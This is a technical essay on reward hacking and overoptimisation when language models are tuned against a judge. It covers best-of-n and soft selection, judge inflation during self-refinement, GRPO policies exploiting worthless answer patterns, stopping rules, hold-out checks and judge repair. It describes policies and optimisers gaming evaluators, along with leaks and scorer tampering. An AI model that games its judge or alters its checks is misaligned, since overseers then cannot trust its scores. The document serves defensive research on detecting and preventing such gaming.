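average of [ quality(u) · uⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + n log u) ] = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for percentiles above e^(−1/n) and negative below that point. At n = 8, the dividing line is the 88th percentile. Increasing n improves the average if the outputs above the line, weighted by the formula, are better than those below it.

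HedgeTune looks for one turning point because Khalaf and colleagues argue that average quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They claim this for any bounded measure of quality, which appears too broad. Suppose Wahi's model had a sixth output with a true quality of 1, the highest proxy score and a base probability of one in 100,000. Average quality would rise to 0.68 at eight candidates, fall to about 0.11 at a thousand and climb to nearly 1 at a million. For best-of-n, average quality does have a single peak if the true quality of outputs rises and then falls as their proxy score increases. A developer should therefore look at the whole estimated curve instead of solving for a single turning point.

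Estimating quality at high values of n also requires many labels on outputs with high proxy scores. With 100 candidates, 63% of winners come from the top 1% of the base policy's outputs by proxy score. A random sample of 200 labelled outputs has about two in that range, so the estimate for n = 100 would depend largely on those two labels. It is better to label extra outputs with high proxy scores and weight them to correct for the oversampling.

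A developer can also keep many candidates but select less greedily. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). When λ is 0 this reproduces the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. As the number of candidates grows, it approaches the policy that solves the KL-penalised problem, with λ equal to 1/β. In Wahi's model, the true quality of that policy peaks at 0.67 when λ is about 6, while ordinary best-of-n falls to 0.10. But at λ = 20 the policy's true quality drops to 0.40, so the developer needs data on true quality to set λ too.

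Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates to one plus a Poisson random variable with mean μ. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. No output's probability rises by more than a factor of μ + 1, the average number of candidates.

The first test of these methods used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a judge that was exactly right except among the top-scoring answers, whose ranking was reversed. When the top 5% was reversed, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n once there were roughly 50 or more candidates. The next tests used small judges trained on preferences from a larger gold model. Where best-of-n overoptimised, choosing the right n or λ recovered the peak in true quality. In some runs the judge's scores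 conflicted with true quality from the start, and the best choice was to use the base policy without selection. This tuning relied on plentiful gold scores, so a developer with only a few hundred expert labels would probably locate the peak less precisely.

### Separating the search from the restraint

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well best-of-n can do even with the ideal n. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs, and let C be the coverage (the average probability ratio) of a good policy that best-of-n is trying to match. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most

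C · log(1/ε) / n + ε · √n

The first term is the risk that none of the candidates is good enough, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from the judge's errors. Best-of-n raises any output's probability by at most a factor of n, so its own coverage is at most n and the judge's average error on the winners is at most ε√n. In Wahi's model ε is 0.126, so this bound is 0.36 at eight candidates and reaches 1 at about 63. The actual gap between proxy score and true quality is below the bound, at 0.10 for eight candidates and 0.66 for a hundred.

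If n is chosen to balance the two terms, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of n does better, whereas the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. Making the judge ten times as accurate therefore improves the guarantee for best-of-n by a factor of only about 4.6. But best-of-n comes close to the best possible guarantee if the good policy makes no output much more probable than the base policy does.

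The weakness comes from using n for two purposes. Raising it finds better outputs but also weakens the only restraint on the judge's errors. Huang and colleagues separate these in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which works as follows:

1. It draws n outputs and gives each the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. It sets λ so that the weights average 1.
2. It draws new outputs one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.
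3. It returns the first output it accepts, or one more draw from the base policy if it accepts none.

This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty of strength β, without any training. For Wahi's model with β = 0.07, the weights are 0 for A and B, 4.6 for C, 6.3 for D and 7.5 for E. C then makes up 74% of the results, and true quality is 0.76, compared with 0.68 for best-of-8. Drawing more outputs makes the sampling more exact but does not shift the results towards E.

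A poor choice of β can still ruin the result. At β = 0.005, only D and E have positive weights and true quality drops to 0.34. The ideal β depends on ε and C, which the developer has to estimate from outside data. For any fixed β, quality is guaranteed not to fall below a certain level however much computation the method uses, although it can decline to that level if it starts higher. On school maths problems scored by an open reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' method did not fall.

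### Revision rounds

In iterative revision, each draft is based on the judge's comments on the previous one, so the drafts are not independent samples and the best-of-n results don't apply. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a judge's scores with human scores over five rounds of revision, starting from 23 real college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as the judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and as the author, rewriting it. Three people then scored each version using the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

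With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The human readers and the judge agreed on continued improvement only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores either stopped improving after one round or got worse in the last few.

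A second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore seems to come from the conversation rather than from a general weakness of the model as a judge. Scoring each draft in a fresh conversation is an easy precaution, but it remains unproven because the loop in this experiment never optimised against the fresh copy.

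The amount of shared history also mattered. Pan and colleagues let the author and the judge each see either one or three previous rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw more than the other, the difference was not statistically significant. With 23 essays in each condition, this doesn't show that unequal histories prevent judge hacking, but it suggests that history length is not the main cause.

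GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but less. Human scores for them lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds and then rose. With a limit of one round, GPT-3.5 would have lost little on most criteria, but GPT-4 would have missed its later gains. Both models are several generations old, so neither result supports a particular limit for current systems.

Wahi's attempt to improve the judge of code quality by revising its instructions gives another measurement by round, again on the 54 directories.

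| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 25 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 28 |
| Average error (points) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The gain in round six came from making the judge give its reasons first. A limit of five rounds would have ended refinement before that gain, and so would a rule to stop after two rounds without progress. The number of rounds was a poor guide to quality because the result depended on what each round changed.

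### What a round limit leaves open

A round limit caps how many times the judge's verdicts can influence the system, but not how much the system changes each time. Suppose one revision adds an instruction to begin every answer with a sentence that the base policy would write once in a million answers. If the system does this every time, its KL divergence from the base policy is at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, after a single round. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 2.7 million candidates to reach the same divergence.

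Quality can drop just as abruptly. One change to a prompt in Wahi's loops lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The change had passed the mechanical checks, and the Teacher, a language model that reviews proposed changes, had approved it. The loop detected the drop only by rerunning the suite, and then restored the old prompt. It also reversed five other approved changes after reruns showed smaller drops.

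A limit should count attempts as well as rounds. When Wahi's system rejects a proposed change, the optimiser can revise it, with up to three attempts for each kind of rejection. If the Teacher wrongly approved 20% of bad changes and its errors on separate drafts were independent, a bad change would have a 49% chance of approval within three attempts (1 − 0.8³).

Memory can make this worse. Wahi's optimiser keeps the conversation during retries, including every objection to its earlier drafts. This makes revision more efficient, but it also gives the optimiser information about what this particular Teacher will accept. If the chance of wrongly approving a bad draft rose from 20% to 35% and then 50% over three attempts, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 74%. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be a better change or only better adapted to the Teacher. Wahi calls the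 limit on retries "a mitigation, not a solution". Restarting the optimiser between attempts would remove the memory but slow revision, and a check that doesn't depend on the Teacher is useful either way.

Wahi also limits what can change within a round, to two edited instructions and one new example. These caps keep each change small enough for a person to review. They still leave several gaps:

- One edit can replace a large block of text, because the cap counts edits and not words.
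- The cap applies to each round separately. Ten rounds can bring 20 edits and ten examples.
- A very short instruction can contain a memorised answer or a trick that works on every input.

The five-output model includes a simplified prompt that can shift probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount. At the largest shift Wahi allows, true quality is 0.60 when the judge overrates the rare outputs D and E. When the judge overrates the common output A instead, true quality is 0.04, far below the base policy's 0.31. Capping the prompt's influence doesn't help if the smallest shift that raises the score also lowers quality.

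To cover the gaps, a developer can compare each new prompt with the original as well as with the previous version, and track its total length and number of examples. Rerunning a fixed set of inputs after each change shows how much behaviour has changed. Wahi's content rules help limit memorisation. New examples must be synthetic and anonymous and must state the general principle they teach, and the Teacher rejects text that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a visible case. The Teacher also checks whether a new rule would still be correct if every case in the suite were replaced. This test allows a specific number from a published standard but not one inferred from the failing cases.

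The optimiser's instructions have to state the same limits that the mechanical check enforces. In Wahi's system, the instructions allowed four edits and three examples per round, but the check allowed only two edits and one example. The optimiser could follow its instructions exactly and still have its work rejected, which used up retries.

### Training steps

A cap on training steps limits how many rewarded outputs the policy can learn from. The effect of each step depends on the learning rate and batch size, so a given number of steps doesn't correspond to a fixed number of nats. When setting the cap, it helps to know how many times a flaw must be rewarded before the policy starts to exploit it.

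Lyu and colleagues measured this for 14 known types of worthless answer, none of which makes a real attempt at the problem. Their policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on maths problems and wrote 256 answers per step, eight for each of 32 problems. They gave every pattern an exposure, the number of rewards it can expect to earn per step at the start:

exposure = answers per step × share showing the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

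If 2% of answers show a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the pattern's exposure over 256 answers is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1.

The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates before training it with the judge. The policy then exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the one that had the highest exposure. It started with the pattern that the judge accepted most readily in only six of those runs, and with the pattern that it produced most often in only two. In six more runs, the researchers seeded two patterns, one more common in the policy's answers and the other more acceptable to the judge, and exposure correctly predicted which one the policy exploited first in all six.

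The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the first of two consecutive tests in which accepted answers of that type had risen by at least 5 percentage points. By then, a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times in the main runs. The simplest cap is therefore 234 divided by the exposure, or 78 steps at an exposure of 3.

That cap is too late, because each reward makes the pattern more common and so speeds up the next ones. The winning patterns earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate in the main runs and at 2.1 to 3.4 times in the two-pattern runs. Allowing for the fastest growth gives

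step cap = 234 / (3.4 × exposure) ≈ 69 / exposure

| Exposure | Typical onset | Early onset | Cautious step cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Step 138 | Step 74 | 34 steps |
| 3 | Step 91 | Step 49 | 23 steps |
| 4 | Step 67 | Step 36 | 17 steps |

The middle columns use a curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the main runs. Early onset is the lower end of the range that should cover 90% of runs. The two-pattern runs had exposures from 3.2 to 4.6, and exploitation began at steps 40 to 60. In all six runs, the simple cap would have come after exploitation began. The cautious cap would have stopped them after 15 to 21 steps, but this isn't an independent test, because the factor of 3.4 comes from the same runs. A cap this tight might also stop a run before the policy has learned anything useful.

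Difficulty matters as much as exposure. All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, while patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 on easy problems went nowhere. Under GRPO, an accepted answer in a group of eight with an acceptance rate of q has an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

The judges that were open to exploitation accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. A worthless answer accepted on a hard problem shifts the policy much more because it is often one of very few rewarded answers in its group. A developer should calculate exposure on the hardest problems in the training set, since an average over all problems could hide the risk.

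A pattern also has to be accepted more often than the average answer, or training will discourage it. In one run the researchers blocked the most exposed pattern by rule and predicted that the next most exposed one would take over. The judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time, barely above its 26% for all answers. The pattern never spread, and the policy exploited a different one. Blocking the first pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, so a step cap needs recalculating after any such fix.

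These figures are a starting point for one kind of run: a single small policy, trained on maths problems with whole-number answers for 300 steps without a KL penalty. The 12 main runs with exploitation began from only three fine-tuned versions of the policy, and the added patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Without seeding, the total exposure would have been below 0.03, and the formula would allow more than 2,000 steps, far more than the researchers tested.

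The formula also works only for patterns that the developer already knows. In the pairing from Wang's experiment that started with 18% accepted wrong answers among its outputs, a batch of 256 would contain about 46 of them, and most would look like ordinary solutions. Treating them as one pattern would give a cap of one or two steps, which is too low to be useful. When errors don't share one recognisable pattern, the developer has to measure quality during the run.

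### An early-stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule for problems with a finite number of states and actions. The rule doesn't require a list of known flaws. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the corresponding frequency in the policy's occupancy measure. The proxy and true rewards can therefore be drawn as two arrows in the space of occupancy measures, with angle θ between them.

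If the next training step moves the policy at angle φ to the proxy arrow, the proxy score rises at a rate proportional to cos φ. In the worst case, the true reward points to the other side of the proxy arrow, at an angle of φ + θ to the step. The true reward still rises if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. That threshold is half the maximum when θ is 30 degrees and 87% when θ is 60 degrees.

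The rate usually declines because the policy runs into limits. Once an action's probability reaches zero, it can't go lower, so the policy has to follow that boundary, and its path then points less directly along the proxy. If the rate declines steadily, the rule picks the stopping point that does best under the least favourable true reward within the angle.

The researchers tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as grid worlds. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task.

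Wahi's five-output model shows how much true quality the rule can sacrifice. The angle between the model's true quality and proxy score is 69 degrees, so the rule requires at least 93% of the maximum rate. Going from one candidate to two achieves 72%, so the rule would forbid even a second candidate, although eight candidates more than double true quality. The rule is this strict because it has to protect against every true reward at that angle, including some that a second candidate would lower.

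For a language model, the distance between occupancy measures would take a lot of computation to estimate, and the estimate would be noisy. The developer also needs an upper limit on θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from how the judge was trained or from expert judgements of true reward. If that limit is too high, the run stops earlier than necessary and loses some reward. If it is too low, true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

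## Deciding when to stop, repair the judge or discard the run

It is safer to decide before the run starts which results will stop it, who can see them, and which checks can overrule the judge. A developer who defines failure only after seeing the scores can usually find a reason to continue.

### Rules to fix before the run

Wahi's prompt loop tests each proposed change p to the current prompt S in two stages:

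apply p if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

keep p if R(S + p) ≥ R(S)

M is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher (the model that reviews changes) approves it, and R is the pass rate on the visible cases. A mechanical rejection is final even if the Teacher approves. This order also saves compute, since the mechanical checks, which need almost none, come first and the rerun, which needs a lot, comes last.

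R is the weak point because the judge marks part of the visible suite. The preamble of favoured vocabulary raised R without improving the system, so the second test would have kept it. The loop ends when R has not improved for three rounds, so it can continue for as long as the optimiser finds new ways to raise the judge's score. This stopping rule also does not use the loop's own overfitting warning. In the companion paper, Wahi argues that a stopping rule needs protected evidence of quality, because quality can start to fall before the judge's score levels off.

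The rules below give the hold-out suite the power to end a run.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Sign of a leak, tampering or escape | Stop at once and preserve the logs |
| Failed mechanical check | Reject the change, whatever the judge or reviewer decided |
| KL, candidate, round or step cap reached | Stop |
| Hold-out score worse than the best so far by a set margin | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
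| No clear hold-out gain at two consecutive checkpoints | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
| Judge's score flat for three rounds | Stop to save computation |

The margin should depend on the number of checks. If quality is not changing, a margin of two standard errors has about a 2% chance of giving a false alarm at each check, and up to a 37% chance of giving at least one over twenty checks. Keeping that second chance below 5% requires a margin of 2.8 standard errors.

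Wahi's scorecard records both pass rates, the retries used, the result of each check, the Teacher's decision and reason, and a summary of the change. A developer should add the judge's version, the KL divergence from the original base policy, and the hold-out result for each case. The case results have to stay sealed. The controlling program can compare them and report only "better", "worse" or "no clear difference" to whoever writes the changes. One-bit feedback would not distinguish a falling score from a flat one. After an alarm, someone who does not work on the system can open the full log.

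### A run with five checkpoints

Suppose the judge's score is the share of visible cases it accepts, and a program marks the answers to 400 hold-out cases.

| Checkpoint | Judge's score | Hold-out pass rate | Hold-out cases passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 232 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 252 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 264 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 260 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 244 | 0.32 |

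The judge's score never stops rising, so a rule based on it would let the run continue. The hold-out score falls by 0.05 between the third and fifth checkpoints. If the two pass rates came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be

√(0.66 × 0.34/400 + 0.61 × 0.39/400) = 0.034

The drop is then about 1.5 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.14, and a hopeful developer could dismiss it as noise.

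But both checkpoints answered the same 400 cases. Suppose 30 cases changed from pass to fail and 10 changed from fail to pass. The other 360 give no reason to prefer either checkpoint. If the two were equally good, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 10 or fewer heads in 40 tosses is 0.0011. Doubling it to allow for a change in either direction gives the p-value for the exact form of McNemar's test, about 0.002. The paired standard error is 0.016, so the same drop of 0.05 is now 3.2 standard errors.

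The developer chose this pair of checkpoints after seeing all five results, which makes a low p-value easier to find. There are ten possible pairs, and multiplying the p-value by ten gives 0.02, which is still good evidence of a decline. This correction works only if the hold-out results did not influence training. The test also requires independent cases, so clauses from one contract should count as a group.

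At the fourth checkpoint, the net loss was only four cases. If 17 cases had got worse and 13 had got better, the p-value would be 0.58, and the program would report no clear difference. It reports a decline at the fifth checkpoint, and the run stops there.

The third checkpoint is the best choice if it clearly beats the second. Its gain of 0.03 is 2.3 standard errors if 20 cases improved and 8 got worse, which meets a margin of two standard errors, but only 1.5 if 40 improved and 28 got worse. In that case the second checkpoint is safer because its gap is smaller. The fourth has no measured advantage over the third, although the judge rates it 0.08 higher.

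Once the developer has used the hold-out suite to choose among five checkpoints, it no longer gives an unbiased score for the winner. The choice carries at most log 5, or 1.6 nats, of information about these 400 cases, so by Russo and Zou's formula the winner's score is too high by at most 0.045 on average. The bias is probably nearer 0.01, because the checkpoints give the same result on most cases. To get an unbiased score, the developer has to run the third checkpoint once on the untouched final set.

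Running the judge on the hold-out answers too, without returning its verdicts to the loop, helps to locate the fault. If it accepts 0.91 of the hold-out answers at the fifth checkpoint, the gap of 0.32 consists of 0.02 from overfitting to the visible cases and 0.30 from grading error. Adding visible cases would hardly help, because the judge wrongly accepts at least 30% of the hold-out answers.

### Patterns that mislead

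| Pattern in the log | Possible cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise, perhaps to 100% | The answers leaked | Look for canary passes; rerun on new cases in a clean workspace | Distrust every score since the answers became accessible |
| Both scores rise steadily | The judge and the referent share a bias | Ask experts to compare old and new outputs blind | Replace the referent and re-score saved checkpoints |
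| The judge's score rises and the hold-out score stays flat | The hold-out suite is too small or too hard | Count the cases that changed; look at the base policy's pass rate | Add cases before drawing a conclusion |
| The gap is large at every checkpoint | The gap was there from the start | Score the base policy | Look at the gap's growth; audit what the judge wrongly accepts |
| The pass rate suddenly drops to zero | A change of format broke the scorer | Read the raw outputs | Fix the scorer and rerun |

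To test for a shared bias, experts should compare the old and new outputs in cases where both scorers gave the new output a higher score. If the experts prefer the new output in only 15 of 30 pairs, the scores probably rose because of something the experts don't value.

A flat hold-out score is informative only if the suite could have detected a gain. If 20 of 400 cases improve and 20 get worse, the 95% interval for the change is about 3 points either way, which rules out a large gain. If one of 19 cases improves and one gets worse, the interval is about 15 points either way. A suite of any size can also be too hard. If the base policy passes 2% of the cases, the system may improve a good deal on ordinary work without passing any more of them.

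A gap between the share of outputs the judge accepts and the share that are correct may do no harm if it was there from the start. If the judge accepts 85% of the base policy's outputs when 60% are correct, and later accepts 90% when 65% are correct, the gap is still 25 points and the 5-point gain is real. If quality instead falls from the first checkpoint, the base policy is the only version worth returning to.

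The last row comes from a failure in one of Wahi's loops. A new instruction made the system return its findings as a list instead of a single object. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the list. Depending on its error handling, the surrounding software either halted the run or recorded a pass rate of 0% and reversed a good change.

### Repairing the judge

The usual repair starts with the wrong outputs that the judge accepted. Developers can add these to a trained reward model's training data with correct labels, or describe the fault in a language-model judge's rubric. They should hold back some examples of each fault and some correct answers to test the repair, since a judge that rejects everything would also reject every known exploit.

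Adding a rubric rule for a known fault may barely change a judge's overall agreement. Two of the unsuccessful rounds in Wahi's work on the code judge added rules limiting the score for such a fault, first memory leaks and then event subscriptions that a program never closes. Each rule changed the number of exact matches by only one, although overall agreement might not reveal an improvement on the few directories with those faults.

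One reason may be that the judge detects a fault but misjudges its importance. It described one library's error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. Telling the judge to look more carefully would not correct that. Wahi proposes that a model check whether a fault is present and a fixed rule then cap the score, for instance at 2 out of 5 for a verified resource leak, but has not tested this design.

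The position of a correction can also matter. Wahi told a system not to call unavailable tools, but put the new line below an older instruction to read a file first. Two of the four affected cases still timed out until Wahi moved the line to the top and stated that it took priority. This was a task prompt, but a judge's rubric could have the same problem.

Next the developer has to choose where to restart training. In the constructed run, suppose the old judge accepted 79% of the hold-out answers at the third checkpoint, but only 66% were correct, so at least 13% were wrong answers that the judge accepted. Resuming from that checkpoint keeps the 8-point gain since the first checkpoint, but if the repair misses some variants of the exploit, the policy may already produce them often. Resetting to the base policy is safer when an audit finds the exploit much more common at the third checkpoint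 than in the base policy. Either way, the KL budget is still measured from the original base policy, and the developer needs to replace any hold-out cases that people read during the repair.

Scores from before and after the repair are not comparable. If the old judge gave the third checkpoint 0.80 and the repaired one gives the same outputs 0.70, a later score of 0.74 is a gain of 0.04, not a loss of 0.06.

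### When the judge and the policy both change

With a fixed judge, only the policy adapts, and a wrong output that scores highly will keep scoring highly. In mutual adaptation, developers also change the judge in response to the policy, and the policy then adapts to the new judge. A rising score may therefore mean that the policy has improved or that the judge has become more lenient, and telling which requires evidence that neither the policy nor the judge can change.

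Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a self-improving system around such evidence. The group, based mainly at Cambridge, starts with a program containing agents that do a task, such as writing papers, and evaluators that judge it. A further agent edits copies of the program, and the search keeps an archive of the results. Its evaluators change by a strict procedure:

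1. Between checkpoints, one frozen evaluator scores all the work.
2. At a checkpoint, the current evaluator and its challengers compete on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with human or objective labels.
3. The search promotes the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy, and keeps the current one if there is a tie.
4. It erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and re-scores old agents when it returns to them.

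The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for the evaluator's accuracy. A challenger that gets its first five cases right scores 0.61, so it can't displace an evaluator with 80 right out of 100, which scores about 0.73. Checkpoints come after evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which keeps the total re-scoring to at most twice the number of evaluations in the run. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents.

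The table compares the best agents from this system with the best from a similar search whose evaluation stayed fixed.

| Task | Fixed evaluation | Replaced evaluators | Final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (28 long coding tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% | Software tests |
| Polyglot (166 coding tasks) | 69.9% | 71.7% | Software tests |
| Paper writing | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four automated reviewers |
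| Olympiad proofs (marks out of 7) | 3.73 | 4.33 | Three automated graders |

The coding gains are small. On DeepSWE the difference is two tasks, and even if those were the only two to change, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.5. The code reviewer was replaced eleven times, and the winning coder appeared after only the third replacement. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests, so the early ones gave the search little guidance. The last accepted 21% of failing patches, but only 35% of passing ones. Most of the edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, and those changes may explain the gain better than the reviewers' verdicts do.

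The gain in paper writing is much larger, but no human expert read the papers. The best writer also used about five times as much search as the baseline, although another writer reached 38.8% with nearly the same amount as the baseline. The four reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers, so its success rate depends heavily on the reviewer. In a separate test with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers by the end of the search and could no longer tell better writers from worse ones.

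Iacob and colleagues also used the failures they discovered to repair the judge. After replacing a paper reviewer, they collected the machine-written papers it had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a candidate reviewer's score came from accepting good papers in the anchor, a quarter from rejecting bad ones, and a quarter from rejecting the collected papers. A reviewer that accepted everything or rejected everything would score 0.5.

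The baseline's reviewer had accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The repaired reviewer accepted both at about 30%, but its agreement with human decisions fell from 84% to 80%. Equal rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody checked whether the collected papers deserved rejection. A developer using this method should collect only outputs that are wrong according to the external referent.

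The anchor limits what replacement can achieve. If the anchor is biased, the search will promote evaluators with the same bias. The search also uses the anchor at every checkpoint, so evaluators can overfit to it, and the researchers kept separate test cases for their final measurements. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues wrote before the DeepSWE experiment that their findings were early results from short runs, and argued that ground truth must remain part of the selection rule.

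*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that changes its metrics and its agents' skills together. Iacob and colleagues say that this system also relies on ground truth to keep the metric reliable.

### When the hold-out judge joins the reward

Developers who find that a hold-out judge catches the training judge's mistakes may want to add its score to the reward. This can improve training, but optimisation then starts to select for outputs that both judges overrate. A later rise in the hold-out judge's score may come from its own errors, so the score no longer provides independent evidence.

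In the Olympiad proofs example, the best prover had evolved alongside one of the three graders in the final panel. That grader gave full marks to 60% of its proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the proofs from a hand-built prover that had not evolved with any of them. There were only 20 problems, so the difference is three or four proofs, but it is in the expected direction. Without the grader it evolved with, the best prover's average fell from 4.33 to 4.03, just below the hand-built prover's 4.08.

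A developer can still promote a hold-out judge for use in training, provided another referent replaces it first. The new referent should score the saved checkpoints before training resumes, so that the developer has a baseline from before optimisation against the promoted judge began.

### Rolling back or discarding

Rolling back to an earlier prompt or set of weights is enough when the developer knows roughly when the fault began and has trustworthy evidence that the earlier version was sound. The constructed run meets both conditions, because the decline came after the third checkpoint and a program marked the hold-out answers throughout.

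Without that evidence, no checkpoint is known to be good, and the developer should discard the run. The main cases are:

- Agents could read the hold-out answers or alter the scorer, and nobody can establish when this began.
- The reference labels were wrong from the start and influenced which changes the loop kept.
- The logs are incomplete, or the agents could edit them.
- The exploit was already common at the first saved checkpoint.

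If the leak can't have begun before the third checkpoint, the first two remain usable. Wrong labels don't always require a new run either. If the developer has saved every version, correcting the labels and re-scoring them all may reveal a good one. But the run optimised for the wrong labels throughout, so the best saved version may be no better than the base policy.

Discarding a run means removing everything that could carry the fault into the next one, including the optimiser's memory, examples added to prompts and any training data the policy generated. The logs and wrongly accepted outputs are the best material for repairing the judge, so they are worth keeping where the next optimiser can't read them.
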